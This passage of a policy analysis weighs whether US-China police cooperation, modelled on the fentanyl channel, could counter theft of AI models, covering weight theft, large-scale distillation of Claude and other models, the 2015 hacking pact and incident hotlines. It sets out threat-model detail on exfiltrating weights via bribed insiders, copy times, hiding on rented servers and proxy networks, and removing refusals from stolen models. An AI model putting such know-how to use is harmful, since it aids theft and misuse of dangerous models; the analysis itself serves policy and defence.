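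The two countries' police may also have been exchanging help directly, which does not require tariffs or trade negotiators. The day before Patel met Wang, China announced that it had handed over an American fugitive, and the United States sent two suspects to China in 2026. Under the new FBI arrangements, Chinese officers have also visited the United States and FBI agents have worked on cases in China, according to a Reuters investigation in The Jerusalem Post. Patel called the partnerships selective, but they have worried American counterintelligence officials. If those officials are right, access for Chinese police is an American concession that does not appear in any trade agreement.

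Chinese commentators still describe the cooperation as conditional. China Economic Net's *China firmly committed to global drug-control cooperation* (2026), a reprinted Xinhua commentary, dates its "sound momentum" to the Busan meeting and the easing of the fentanyl tariff, and says that maintaining the progress requires "equality and mutual respect" from both sides. It does not mention the Supreme Court. The Phoenix commentary says that Washington cancelled the 10% duty after Busan, but Washington only halved a 20% duty, and the court removed the rest. In this version, China's cooperation was a response to American goodwill, so its continuation after the ruling needs no explanation.

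The narrowest version of the purchase theory, in which China was trading police help for relief from one tariff, now looks wrong, because China kept cooperating after that tariff was struck down in February. But the wider relationship was unusually good all year, so 2026 is weak evidence of whether the channel would survive a serious quarrel. The July duty was only a minor dispute, since China had already signalled that it would accept a replacement at that level. In June, Liu told Congress that the Biden and Trump approaches had both produced some results, but that neither had yet produced a measurable and durable enforcement system. The cases announced since then are better evidence than Liu had, though the announcements still don't include regular figures for prosecutions or seizures.

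### October to December

The duties do not seem to have changed in the autumn. On 23 September, Bessent announced that the two governments would extend their trade truce from 10 November to 10 January 2027, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). China put its side into effect on 9 November, keeping a 10% duty on American goods, leaving a further 24% suspended and extending its waivers on critical minerals. The United States extended its suspension of measures on shipping and on affiliates of Entity List companies, as Ma (2026) reported in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*.

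In its notice, China noted Washington's repeated statements that it intended to use Section 301 to replace the tariffs the court had struck down, and said it would adjust its own duties "in light of developments", according to gCaptain's *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026). This suggests that Chinese officials still expected more American duties. Washington had a second Section 301 investigation open, into excess industrial capacity. If it leads to a duty of more than 7.5% on Chinese goods, the total will exceed the ceiling that China said it would accept. A court might also strike down the July duty. Small businesses sued within hours of its announcement, according to CSIS's *Section 301 Tariffs and China*.

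Meanwhile, the two governments were negotiating lower tariffs. In mid-November Bessent said they would seek better tariff terms on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to EconoTimes' *US and China seek better tariff terms for $30 billion in goods* (2026). Neither these talks nor the truce extension seems to have included anything new on drugs.

No new joint arrests or precursor controls seem to have followed the September summit, even though Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. That counts slightly against the idea that China introduces a new control for every meeting, although it may have had little left to announce two months after the September summit.

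On 18 November, El Imparcial's *China acusa a Estados Unidos de difamarla por la crisis del fentanilo* (2026) reported that Chinese diplomats had accused the United States of defaming China over precursors and had blamed the crisis on American regulation and the abuse of medicines. Wang Wenbin had made much the same argument in August 2022 to defend the suspension of cooperation. This time, neither government announced that it was stopping any cooperation.

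## AI model theft: the accusations of 2026 and the channels that exist

In September 2026, the same month the two governments announced the Texas drug arrests, the FBI publicly accused Chinese companies of taking the abilities of American AI models on an industrial scale. None of the four joint FBI-MPS groups deals with AI theft.

### What a thief can take

A trained AI model is a file of learned numbers, called its weights. With a trillion weights, the file takes up roughly one or two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying the file without permission is weight theft. It gives the thief the complete model, which they can run unobserved and train to stop refusing dangerous requests. In the best-known case, a leak in early 2023, Meta sent the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who had applied for them, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum.

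Developers also have training secrets, such as how they choose data, design a model and keep thousands of chips working together. These help a rival build its own model more cheaply, though the rival still needs chips and engineers. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying the company's confidential files on AI chips and software while secretly working with companies in China. A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026. That case rested on files, but an engineer who changes jobs also remembers a good deal that police have no way to find.

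Distillation means training a model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. American agencies call it theft when a rival does it at scale against the provider's terms. The rival gets an approximation of some of the model's abilities without breaking in or taking any files. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, wrote in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

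### Whom a police channel could catch

The thief's identity matters as much as what is taken. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and sorts attackers into five levels, from amateurs to the best state hacking units on a top-priority operation. Police can do something about attackers at the lower levels. The table gives a rough judgement for the main combinations of thief and what is taken.

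| What is taken | Likely thief | Crime in both countries? | Fit with a police channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Criminal hackers, or an insider who sells them | Yes | Good, if neither government wants to protect the thief |
| Weights | A state's hackers or its contractors | On paper | Poor, because police would be investigating their own state |
| Training secrets | An employee who leaves for a rival | Yes for copied files, doubtful for memory | Partial |
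| Abilities, by distillation | An AI company | Unclear | Poor |

Chinese criminal law, like American law, punishes breaking into computers to take data and stealing trade secrets. If a gang stole model weights, China therefore could not refuse a formal request about the theft on the ground that the conduct is legal in China. Distillation is much harder to fit under these laws, because breaking a provider's terms of use is usually a civil matter, although opening accounts under false names might be fraud.

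Criminal and state hacking also overlap in China. In March 2025 the Justice Department charged eight employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, and two MPS officers. Prosecutors alleged that i-Soon sometimes hacked on the instructions of Chinese security agencies and sometimes on its own initiative, then sold the agencies what it found. If that is right, American agents who report a theft of model weights to the MPS could be reporting it to an agency that buys from the thieves.

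Victims may not report thefts. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. The company did not tell the FBI, because its executives thought the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government, which is the kind of case a police channel suits best.

### The accusations of July and September

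On 22 July 2026 American officials accused Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, of distilling its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of possible sanctions. According to Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026), the Commerce Department was also investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies were using advanced American chips illegally. Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. Beijing was considering whether to retaliate by limiting foreigners' access to Chinese models.

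Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Reuters that Chinese retaliation could prevent both the AI talks planned for September and the presidents' meeting that month, depending on how many companies Washington punished and how. Both took place, as did the July police talks in Beijing, two days after the accusation against Moonshot. This shows that the talks could continue under a threat of sanctions, which is a weaker test than the actual penalties Triolo was discussing.

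On 8 September, about two weeks before Xi Jinping arrived in Washington, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency repeated the accusation in more detail in a joint advisory. Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that they named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that Chinese developers had been extracting abilities from Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok since at least late 2024.

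The agencies alleged that the companies sent requests through several routes to gain access they were not entitled to, and cut costs by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. They called this "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", but the wrong they identified was a breach of the American companies' terms of use. The Associated Press report mentions no criminal charges. From its description of the conduct, Chinese police would probably find it hard to identify a Chinese law that was broken.

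The agencies also wrote that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". The accusation is serious, but it would take little for it to be true. American companies had been making such accusations in public for months, so by September Chinese officials could have learned of them from the news. Awareness is also much less than ordering or paying for the work. The phrase matters more for diplomacy, because it turned a complaint about four companies into one about the state.

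China's Foreign Ministry responded the next day. Spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to its own technological strength. In the remarks the Associated Press quoted, Mao did not address the shared subscriptions or the routing of requests. Mao also called for more cooperation on AI, and China did not cancel the talks. None of the four companies responded immediately.

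China had reacted differently in May 2014. When the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, China immediately suspended a joint working group on cyber issues. The 2026 advisory was milder because it exposed nobody to arrest, and it came two weeks before a state visit. Criminal charges against employees of the four companies would be closer to the 2014 case.

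### The dialogue and the incident channel

The first AI talks took place in New York on 20 September, during trade negotiations between Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers them in one sentence. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported that the two delegations discussed a communication channel for AI concerns. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry then called the session the first dialogue on AI and placed it under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. The officials named in these accounts work on finance and trade, and none is a police officer.

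After the presidents met, each government published its own statement, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on the same subjects, with the next exchange "in November 2026". Both also promised a communication channel for "incidents" without defining the word.

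The two governments use different names because Donald Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The difference is probably harmless in itself, but it is a small sign of how differently the two sides can record the same conversation.

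Neither text mentions theft, and neither did the officials and commentators who later described the agenda. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, draws on people close to the negotiations. It lists the expected topics as how to grade risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to bring other countries into the discussion.

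The incident channel would also be an awkward place to raise theft. Bessent described it as a way for either government to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government sending such a notice asks for little in return, whereas a government reporting theft asks the other to investigate its own citizens. The channel offers no help against distillation by Alibaba, but an American official might use it if criminals stole a dangerous model and could release it in either country, because both governments would then want the warning.

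Even the arrangements for accidents lack detail. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff it. Christopher LaRoche warned in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, which EconoTimes cites, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information.

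From the start, China has made the dialogue conditional on the state of relations. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun calls it integral to a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The dialogue is conditional on the American side too, since American officials are running it through the trade talks.

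### Whether the dialogue has met

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 8 October a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, and Mao Ning referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to Beijing Daily. The obvious occasion was the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Bessent had said the presidents' meeting there would advance the dialogue.

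Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Xi also praised cooperation on drugs, online fraud and the return of illegal immigrants, and said it could deepen on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", the same words Guo had used about AI. The report does not mention theft or a session of the AI dialogue.

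Bessent described a more specific result the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. Xinhua reports no such agreement. Bessent also said the presidents had not discussed spying allegations involving the chip designer Nvidia. China calls those allegations a smear, and Nvidia has said it has no reason to believe that anyone compromised its secrets. The presidents evidently preferred not to discuss espionage in the AI industry.

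In a Caixin opinion column on 24 November, Gilad Abiri still listed the dialogue's next session as due that month. Neither government seems to have announced one since. Officials may have met quietly, or the two sides may regard the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. The trade quarrel can't have helped. Three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the curbs would test the détente.

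### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The closest precedent for a channel against AI theft is an agreement that Barack Obama and Xi announced on 25 September 2015. Its origins resemble those of the 2026 talks. That summer American officials disclosed that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that profited from hacking, and weeks before Xi's state visit China sent its security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to negotiate. The threat of sanctions led to a promise about theft, but in 2026 the two governments agreed to talk about accidents instead.

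According to the White House's *Fact Sheet: President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), both governments promised not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Each also promised to promptly answer the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, investigate cybercrime coming from its territory and report back on the results.

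A ministerial dialogue would check how quickly and how well each side answered requests. The US Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security led for the United States, and a minister led for China, joined by the MPS, the Ministry of State Security and the Ministry of Justice. The dialogue was to meet twice a year, with a hotline for stalled requests. This arrangement was much stronger than the AI dialogue because it included police and prosecutors and gave them a duty to answer.

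The 2015 promise had gaps that matter for AI. It did not cover spying for national security, and a state could plausibly say it wanted an advanced AI model for its military. It covered hacking, so it would not clearly apply to a company that queried a model through paid accounts. "Knowingly support" is also a higher standard than the "awareness" that American agencies alleged in 2026. China could therefore argue that it had kept the promise, even if the promise were fully in force and every allegation in the advisory were true.

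*Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by the security company FireEye, studied 262 break-ins by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China. The monthly number fell from more than 60 in early 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye attributed it to several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of Chinese hackers and American pressure. It also thought that the remaining operations were more focused, so the theft of secrets may not have fallen as much as the number of break-ins. FireEye could count only the intrusions it found, and careful hackers are harder to find.

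Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the agreement, starting the day after the announcement. It said it had stopped the attempts. They might have been operations that nobody had yet called off, but they suggest that Xi's promise did not immediately reach everyone who hacked for the state.

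The dialogue met in December 2015, June 2016 and December 2016. The two sides agreed on guidelines for requesting help and set up the hotline. In 2017 the Trump administration merged the work into a broader Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue, which also covered drugs, fugitives and the return of illegal immigrants. The new dialogue met only once, on 4 October 2017, and both governments said they would continue to carry out the 2015 agreement. Neither government announced an end to the dialogue, so neither had to explain why it stopped, and there was nothing to formally restore.

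Most American findings that China had breached the agreement came after the meetings had stopped. In November 2017 prosecutors charged three Chinese employees of the security company Boyusec with hacking businesses including Siemens. Reuters reported that American officials had first asked Beijing for help in stopping the company, the kind of request the agreement was supposed to handle, and had received no meaningful response. A year later Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement, though he acknowledged that attacks had dropped dramatically after it. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two hackers it accused of working with the Ministry of State Security to steal from technology companies, and said the campaign violated China's commitment.

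By then the Trump administration was in a trade war with China and had used cyber theft to justify tariffs, which is a reason for some caution about its findings. But Britain, which had no such tariffs to defend, said the same day that the hacking broke China's 2015 promise to Britain. The U.S.-China agreement probably contributed to a real reduction in commercial hacking for one to three years, but it did not give the United States a way to make China act when a particular request mattered.

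### The call China declined in 2023

A hotline also works only if the other side is willing to answer. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon that had led Antony Blinken to put off a trip to Beijing. The Pentagon said it immediately asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry said a few days later that the shootdown had not created the right atmosphere for the two militaries to talk.

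The two countries' defence ministries had had a telephone link since 2008, so the equipment existed, but the channel failed in the kind of emergency it was meant for. China had already cancelled several military exchanges over Taiwan in August 2022, and it was unlikely to want a conversation in which the Americans would ask about a spy balloon. The governments could still talk when they chose to, and Blinken met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Munich two weeks later.

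US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin did not have a substantive conversation with a Chinese defence minister until April 2024, about 17 months after the previous one. At the September 2026 summit, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

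## Applying the fentanyl record to a channel against AI model theft

The fentanyl record is a useful guide to an AI channel only where the two crimes resemble each other. American agencies describe both weight theft and distillation as theft, but the table lists them separately because Chinese police would see them very differently.

| | Fentanyl trade | Weight theft by criminals | Distillation by companies |
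|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed offence | Yes for listed chemicals, disputed for unlisted ones | Yes | No |
| Shared victim | Mostly American victims | Yes, if criminals use the model in both countries | No |
| Suspects tied to the state | Rarely, since most sellers are small | Sometimes | Large companies that China values |
| Something to count | Arrests, seizures, export licences, payments | Very few known cases | Accounts and requests |
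| Price the United States can offer | Entity List removal, lower tariffs | Similar help in return | Chips, relief from sanctions |
| International body | INCB and the UN drug lists | None | None |

### Offences and victims

Stealing model weights is a clearer offence than selling fentanyl. Breaking into a company's computers to copy its files is a crime in both countries, and officials do not have to list each model first. A fentanyl seller could escape Chinese law by changing one group of atoms in the drug, but a thief who alters some of the numbers in a stolen file has still stolen it, although the alteration would make the theft harder to prove.

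Distillation is closer to the trade in unlisted precursors. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation a "legitimate and useful technique" in AI research. The agencies object to its scale, what the Chinese companies extracted and how they got access. Chinese officials could reply, as they do about unlisted chemicals, that China has no law against it. Felbab-Brown's testimony for Brookings suggested that China could charge precursor sellers with conspiracy or fraud instead, and accounts opened under false names might allow similar charges over distillation. But China is not known to have taken that advice on precursors.

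The United States has one advantage in countering distillation. It could only ask China for customer checks on fentanyl precursors, but the companies whose models are being distilled are American, so it can demand customer checks from them directly.

China's best reason to help against weight theft is that criminals with a powerful model could attack Chinese people too. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that talks with China would cover how to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Semafor reported. He expected discussions on a "protocol" against such proliferation to start within four to eight weeks, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) includes no such protocol in its summary of the September agreement.

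The joint work on online fraud suggests that China and the United States cooperate more when a crime has victims in both countries, as online fraud does. According to Xinhua, the Dubai operation closed nine fraud centres and caught 276 suspects, about thirteen times as many people as Chinese police arrested in the Texas drug case.

China's interest in stolen weights would depend on the model, though. Chinese companies already publish the weights of strong models that anyone, including criminals, can download, so Chinese police would have reason to worry about a stolen American model only if it could do something dangerous that those models can't. Kyle Chan warns in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* (Hass and Chan) that criminals will look for the least restricted model in either country. Chan proposes non-binding common guidelines and limited sharing of information about attempted misuse.

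Cooperation between the American and Chinese governments may also not be enough, because a gang that loses its servers in China can rent others elsewhere. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese experts from a long-running unofficial dialogue consider whether such cooperation would be sufficient.

### Suspects, numbers and prices

Felbab-Brown testified that Beijing rarely acts against the leaders of large criminal syndicates unless they damage a narrow set of government interests. Most precursor sellers are too small for this reluctance to protect them, but the companies accused of distillation are large. The American agencies named six, the four that the Associated Press reported plus MiniMax and StepFun, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. If that is true, an American request to stop it would amount to asking Chinese police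 to shut down much of their country's AI industry. A small gang with stolen weights would be easier to pursue, unless it also sold to Chinese security agencies, as prosecutors say the hacking company i-Soon did.

On drugs, American officials depended on China for figures on arrests and closures. American companies can count the requests used for distillation themselves, and the agencies cite billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, across millions of exchanges. But these counts measure what the Chinese companies requested, which may be a poor guide to how much their models gained. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) notes that Moonshot released Kimi K3 only 15 days after Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5, and quotes Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute as saying that this was too little time to copy Fable 5. That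 argument is weakened by the word "restored", which implies that some people had access earlier. Still, outsiders can't settle the dispute by counting requests.

Weight theft has the opposite problem. So few cases are known that a channel might go a year without one whether or not it was effective.

Chips are the most obvious thing the United States could offer China. In December 2025 it cleared exports of Nvidia's advanced H200 chip in return for 25% of the proceeds. Khalid writes that China then told customs officers to block the chips and told companies to hold their orders. Khalid infers from this that Beijing will not trade away technological self-sufficiency, but China may only have disliked those terms. Either way, chips would be a lot to give up for the arrest of one gang, whereas taking a police laboratory off an export list did the United States almost no economic harm.

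The two countries' police could instead trade help with investigations. Fentanyl precursors flow in only one direction across the Pacific, but Chinese AI developers also have secrets that could be stolen. According to Reuters, Beijing was considering in July whether to limit foreigners' access to Chinese models. Such limits make sense as retaliation only if China believes that access is valuable. An FBI promise to investigate thefts from Chinese companies might therefore have some value to Beijing.

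AI has no equivalent of the drug treaties. The UN convention against cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, covers computer break-ins and provides for contact points available 24 hours a day. It has no independent board like the INCB to collect reports, and no list to which members could add a dangerous model.

### A gang with stolen weights on servers in China

Suppose a criminal gang with no link to any government bribes an employee of an American developer, copies a one-terabyte file of model weights and puts it on rented servers in China. This is close to the best case for police cooperation, because the offence is clear and neither government wants to protect the thieves.

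Copying one terabyte takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, a common speed for an office connection, and about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take about 6.2 hours to copy at the slower speed if stored at one byte each. The table compares these times with the drug record.

| Interval in the drug record | Length | One-terabyte copies that one gigabit connection could make |
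|---|---|---|
| Tip to arrests, Texas case, 2026 | About 3.5 months | About 1,100 |
| Suspension to the Woodside summit | 467 days | About 5,000 |
| Suspension to the first working group meeting | 543 days | About 5,900 |
| Tip to sentences, Wuhan case | About 38 months | About 12,500 |

A gang doesn't need a thousand copies, because one on a disk in another country is enough to defeat a seizure. The last column only shows how far apart the two timescales are. Even if Chinese police had been ten times faster in the Texas case, the gang would still have had more than a week.

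The Texas interval is probably also too optimistic an estimate, since Chinese police already had a related case open when they received the names from the United States. They had no such head start in the Wuhan case. According to Global Times' *2 individuals sentenced in China for illegal sale of controlled stimulants* (2026), the DEA told the MPS about the arrest of a Chinese national, and police had to trace the Xias from there. The father and son had been registering shell companies since May 2021 and had hired people to invent details about the companies' production and transport. A gang renting servers would probably hide behind similar companies.

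The theft might also happen during a suspension like the one in 2022. The FBI might then get a message through, as the DEA apparently did in June 2023, but nobody in China would have promised to act on it.

Seizing stolen model weights creates another problem that seizing drugs doesn't. Police can destroy fentanyl, which governments can easily get anyway, but a server holding model weights gives them a working copy of something their own government may want. They could copy the weights before returning or wiping the original, and American officials would have no way to find out. Even a tip from the FBI would tell a foreign government where to find the file. The FBI might therefore delay or withhold the tip while the gang went on selling.

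American officials could reduce this risk by asking only that the hosting company disconnect and wipe the server. They could send a fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, so that the company could check for an exact match without receiving any weights. But the fingerprint stops working once the gang changes a single number in the file, and the company could copy the server before wiping it. The FBI would probably be most willing to share a tip when the gang was about to publish the weights anyway, because little secrecy would be left to protect.

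### What police can still stop after the file is copied

Traffickers have to keep making fentanyl because people use it up, so an arrest after three and a half months still prevents later shipments. Stolen model weights don't run out with use, so on this view a slow channel is of some use against drugs but almost none against weight theft, where the damage is complete within hours.

Even when police are too late to recover the file, they can still act against the gang, which has to make money from it. An H200 holds 141 gigabytes in its fast memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least eight such chips just to load. Someone has to rent or buy them, pay for electricity and find customers. This work continues for as long as the business does, so police can interrupt it after three months as well as after three days.

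Investigators can already see a large trade in resold AI access. *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru found more than 10,000 proxy servers, which it calls "transfer stations", hiding malicious AI activity that comes from China. Businesses often use similar servers legitimately, to store repeated queries and cut costs. The American agencies describe a grey market of transfer stations that let customers get around American companies' geographic restrictions. These servers pass requests on to the companies' own models and are not known to run stolen weights. But if a private company could find 10,000 of them, a gang selling access to a stolen model would struggle to hide from police who wanted to find it.

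Thieves also have a reason to steal again, because a stolen model loses value as developers release better ones. A gang that wants to keep its customers has to steal the next version. Arresting the gang, or the employee it bribed, could prevent that theft even if the first stolen model can't be recovered.

The argument fails for thieves who don't want money. Police have nothing to interrupt when a gang posts the weights on a public forum, as someone did with Meta's LLaMA in 2023, or when it runs the model privately for its own attacks, at least until it attacks someone. A police channel would therefore help most against commercial gangs, which also most resemble precursor sellers.

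### Design choices

A formal agreement would do little to protect the channel, since the 2000 agreement on legal assistance did not stop China from suspending that work in 2022. A short memorandum would be quicker to write. It should list the conduct both sides treat as a crime, such as copying by insiders and break-ins, and leave out distillation, which the two governments would argue about for months. Prosecutors who want evidence for an American court would still need the 2000 agreement.

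Contact between technical staff has a better record. Drug officials were meeting again months before the Woodside summit. The two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and had held no more by spring 2026, but unofficial talks between experts continued, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*.

Experts can keep talking partly because they have little power to act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Dialogue* finds that in both countries the people who know most about testing models often lack authority, while those with authority lack the knowledge. It lists nine American offices or pairs of offices that could contribute, none of them clearly in charge. This split between knowledge and authority matters less for theft than for AI safety in general,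 because police already have the power to search a building. They would mainly need an engineer on call who could recognise a model file.

Reporting to an international body is a slow way to protect cooperation. The UN drug treaties did not stop China from pausing its reports to the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), though China did eventually control every fentanyl precursor on the UN lists. A new body for AI theft would take years to set up and would respond too slowly to the theft of a model file. It might be more useful for listing hosting companies that repeatedly ignore warnings, since those companies can move between countries.

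*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends regular meetings with a narrow scope that both sides see some value in. Its model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, an awkward choice because China cancelled the meetings under that agreement in August 2022. But the presidents restored them at Woodside without any visible American concession, whereas resuming drug cooperation did involve one. This fits the paper's point about mutual value. A channel that both sides need may still be suspended, but restoring it should take fewer concessions.

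Meetings on a fixed calendar would also help separate the channel from summits. China timed its new chemical controls around presidential meetings, and the response to a stolen model can't wait for the next one. The simplest arrangement would be to add theft of model weights to the FBI and MPS group on online fraud, which already deals with criminals, servers and payments. This would keep theft out of the AI dialogue, which has so far met during trade consultations, as Xinhua reported. It would not protect the channel from a general suspension like the one in 2022.

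Metrics were the weakest part of the drug channel. Liu recommends that Congress require an assessment every six months, with a classified annex, covering, among other things, how quickly Chinese regulators respond to newly identified chemicals and whether sellers reappear under new names. Both measures would suit AI theft. Since there may be very few cases, the two sides should also test the channel between them. Each could send a harmless request every month and record how many hours the other takes to acknowledge it and to reach the right local police. If one government stopped answering, the other would find out before an emergency, whereas nobody discovered the problem with the defence hotline until China declined the American call in 2023.

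With fentanyl, both governments made the mistake of granting a large concession in one step before getting much in return. Smaller concessions after each result would have limited what either side could lose. But a channel against model theft could use this approach only with a steady supply of results, and weight theft may not provide one. Rewarding each arrest would also give China a benefit from having thieves to arrest. If the United States makes concessions at all, it should make them in return for fast replies, which China can deliver every month.

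### Whether to link the channel to trade

The best argument for linking the channel to trade is that police have little to offer that interests a president. Liu credits Donald Trump's tariffs with making fentanyl a top-level issue, and China issued its licence rule for 13 precursors eleven days after the Busan summit. American drug officials without such leverage had asked for customer checks for years and got only voluntary guidance. China's 2015 promise on commercial hacking also followed a threat of sanctions. If Chinese hosting companies ignored American requests about stolen models, a trade threat might be the only way to make Beijing press them.

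But the drug record also shows the risks of this approach. The Counternarcotics Working Group fell apart after the tariffs of early 2025, and a year later a court removed even that leverage. Liu warns that tariffs can encourage Beijing to offer visible new rules without sustained local enforcement. On AI, the result might be a well-publicised campaign against hackers that leaves a particular server in Wuhan online.

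The tariff threat would also be hard to use over a single theft. Raising the fentanyl tariff again would have put the wider trade truce at risk, and fentanyl was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. American officials would be even less likely to take that risk over one gang's theft, and Chinese officials would know it.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the AI dialogue should be a regular exchange between experts, without trading concessions, and that an agenda including model theft is too ambitious for the next round of talks. At Geneva in 2024, American technical experts met Chinese foreign policy officials who wanted export controls lifted. Any link to trade would bring chips back into the discussion, and the two governments disagree much more about chips than about keeping stolen models from criminals.

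Liu wants to combine standing channels with economic pressure. The combination makes sense for precursors, where the United States wants China to change its laws and police a whole industry. For weight theft, the United States mainly needs someone in China to answer quickly, and pressure on the whole economy is a poor way to get that.

Washington could therefore pursue distillation, which is mostly a dispute between companies, through trade talks and sanctions, and leave the theft of model weights by criminals to the police. China might still link the two. Felbab-Brown writes that the United States has long hoped to separate police cooperation from the rest of the relationship, but she doubts that Beijing will ever agree. The two would also be hard to keep separate if investigators found that a company accused of distillation had bought stolen weights from a gang.
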